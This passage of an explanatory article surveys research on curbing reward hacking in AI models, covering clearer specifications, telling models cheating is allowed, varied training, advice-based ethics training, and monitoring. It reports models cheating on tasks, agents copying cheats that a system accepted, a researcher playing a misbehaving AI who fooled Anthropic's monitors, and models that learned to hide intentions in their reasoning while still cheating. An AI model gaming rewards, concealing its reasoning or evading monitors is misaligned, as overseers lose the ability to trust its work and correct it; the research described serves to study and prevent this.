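Clearer specifications help. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models cheated substantially less when they could decline an impossible task or when the instructions ruled out particular exploits, but they still cheated sometimes. Rogero says most sources agree that tests with fewer loopholes also reduce cheating, but adds that more capable models find more ways to cheat on hard tasks.

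A stranger remedy is to tell a model during training that reward hacking is allowed. If it then cheats, it is following instructions, so training doesn't reward it for disobedience. Rogero reports that this makes a model that learns to cheat less likely to pick up other bad behaviour, such as deception, as a result. Researchers don't fully understand why the remedy works, and it has known gaps.

The case for varied training is stronger. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to find them anywhere. But the designer has to vary the right thing. The original levels already had many different layouts, which didn't help because the coin was always at the end. In a maze where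 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese, the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until they varied that location over quite a large area.

Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that designers don't always have to foresee which variation matters. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas much like those in their tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Such training is risky because it makes the test a worse guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

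They then tried training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act. This training worked as well on the tests as the larger set of examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it gave the best overall result on a separate audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that such training would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

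Monitoring can detect cheating without stopping it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82 percent when it showed that the system had accepted the cheat. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

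Monitors can also read the private reasoning that models write before they act. METR considered this likely to work for the leading models of early 2026, because they needed to reason in words to do hard tasks. One of its researchers, playing a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Developers can lose this advantage by using the monitor's verdicts as part of the reward. Rogero describes research in which models trained this way learned to conceal their intentions when writing out their reasoning, while continuing to cheat.
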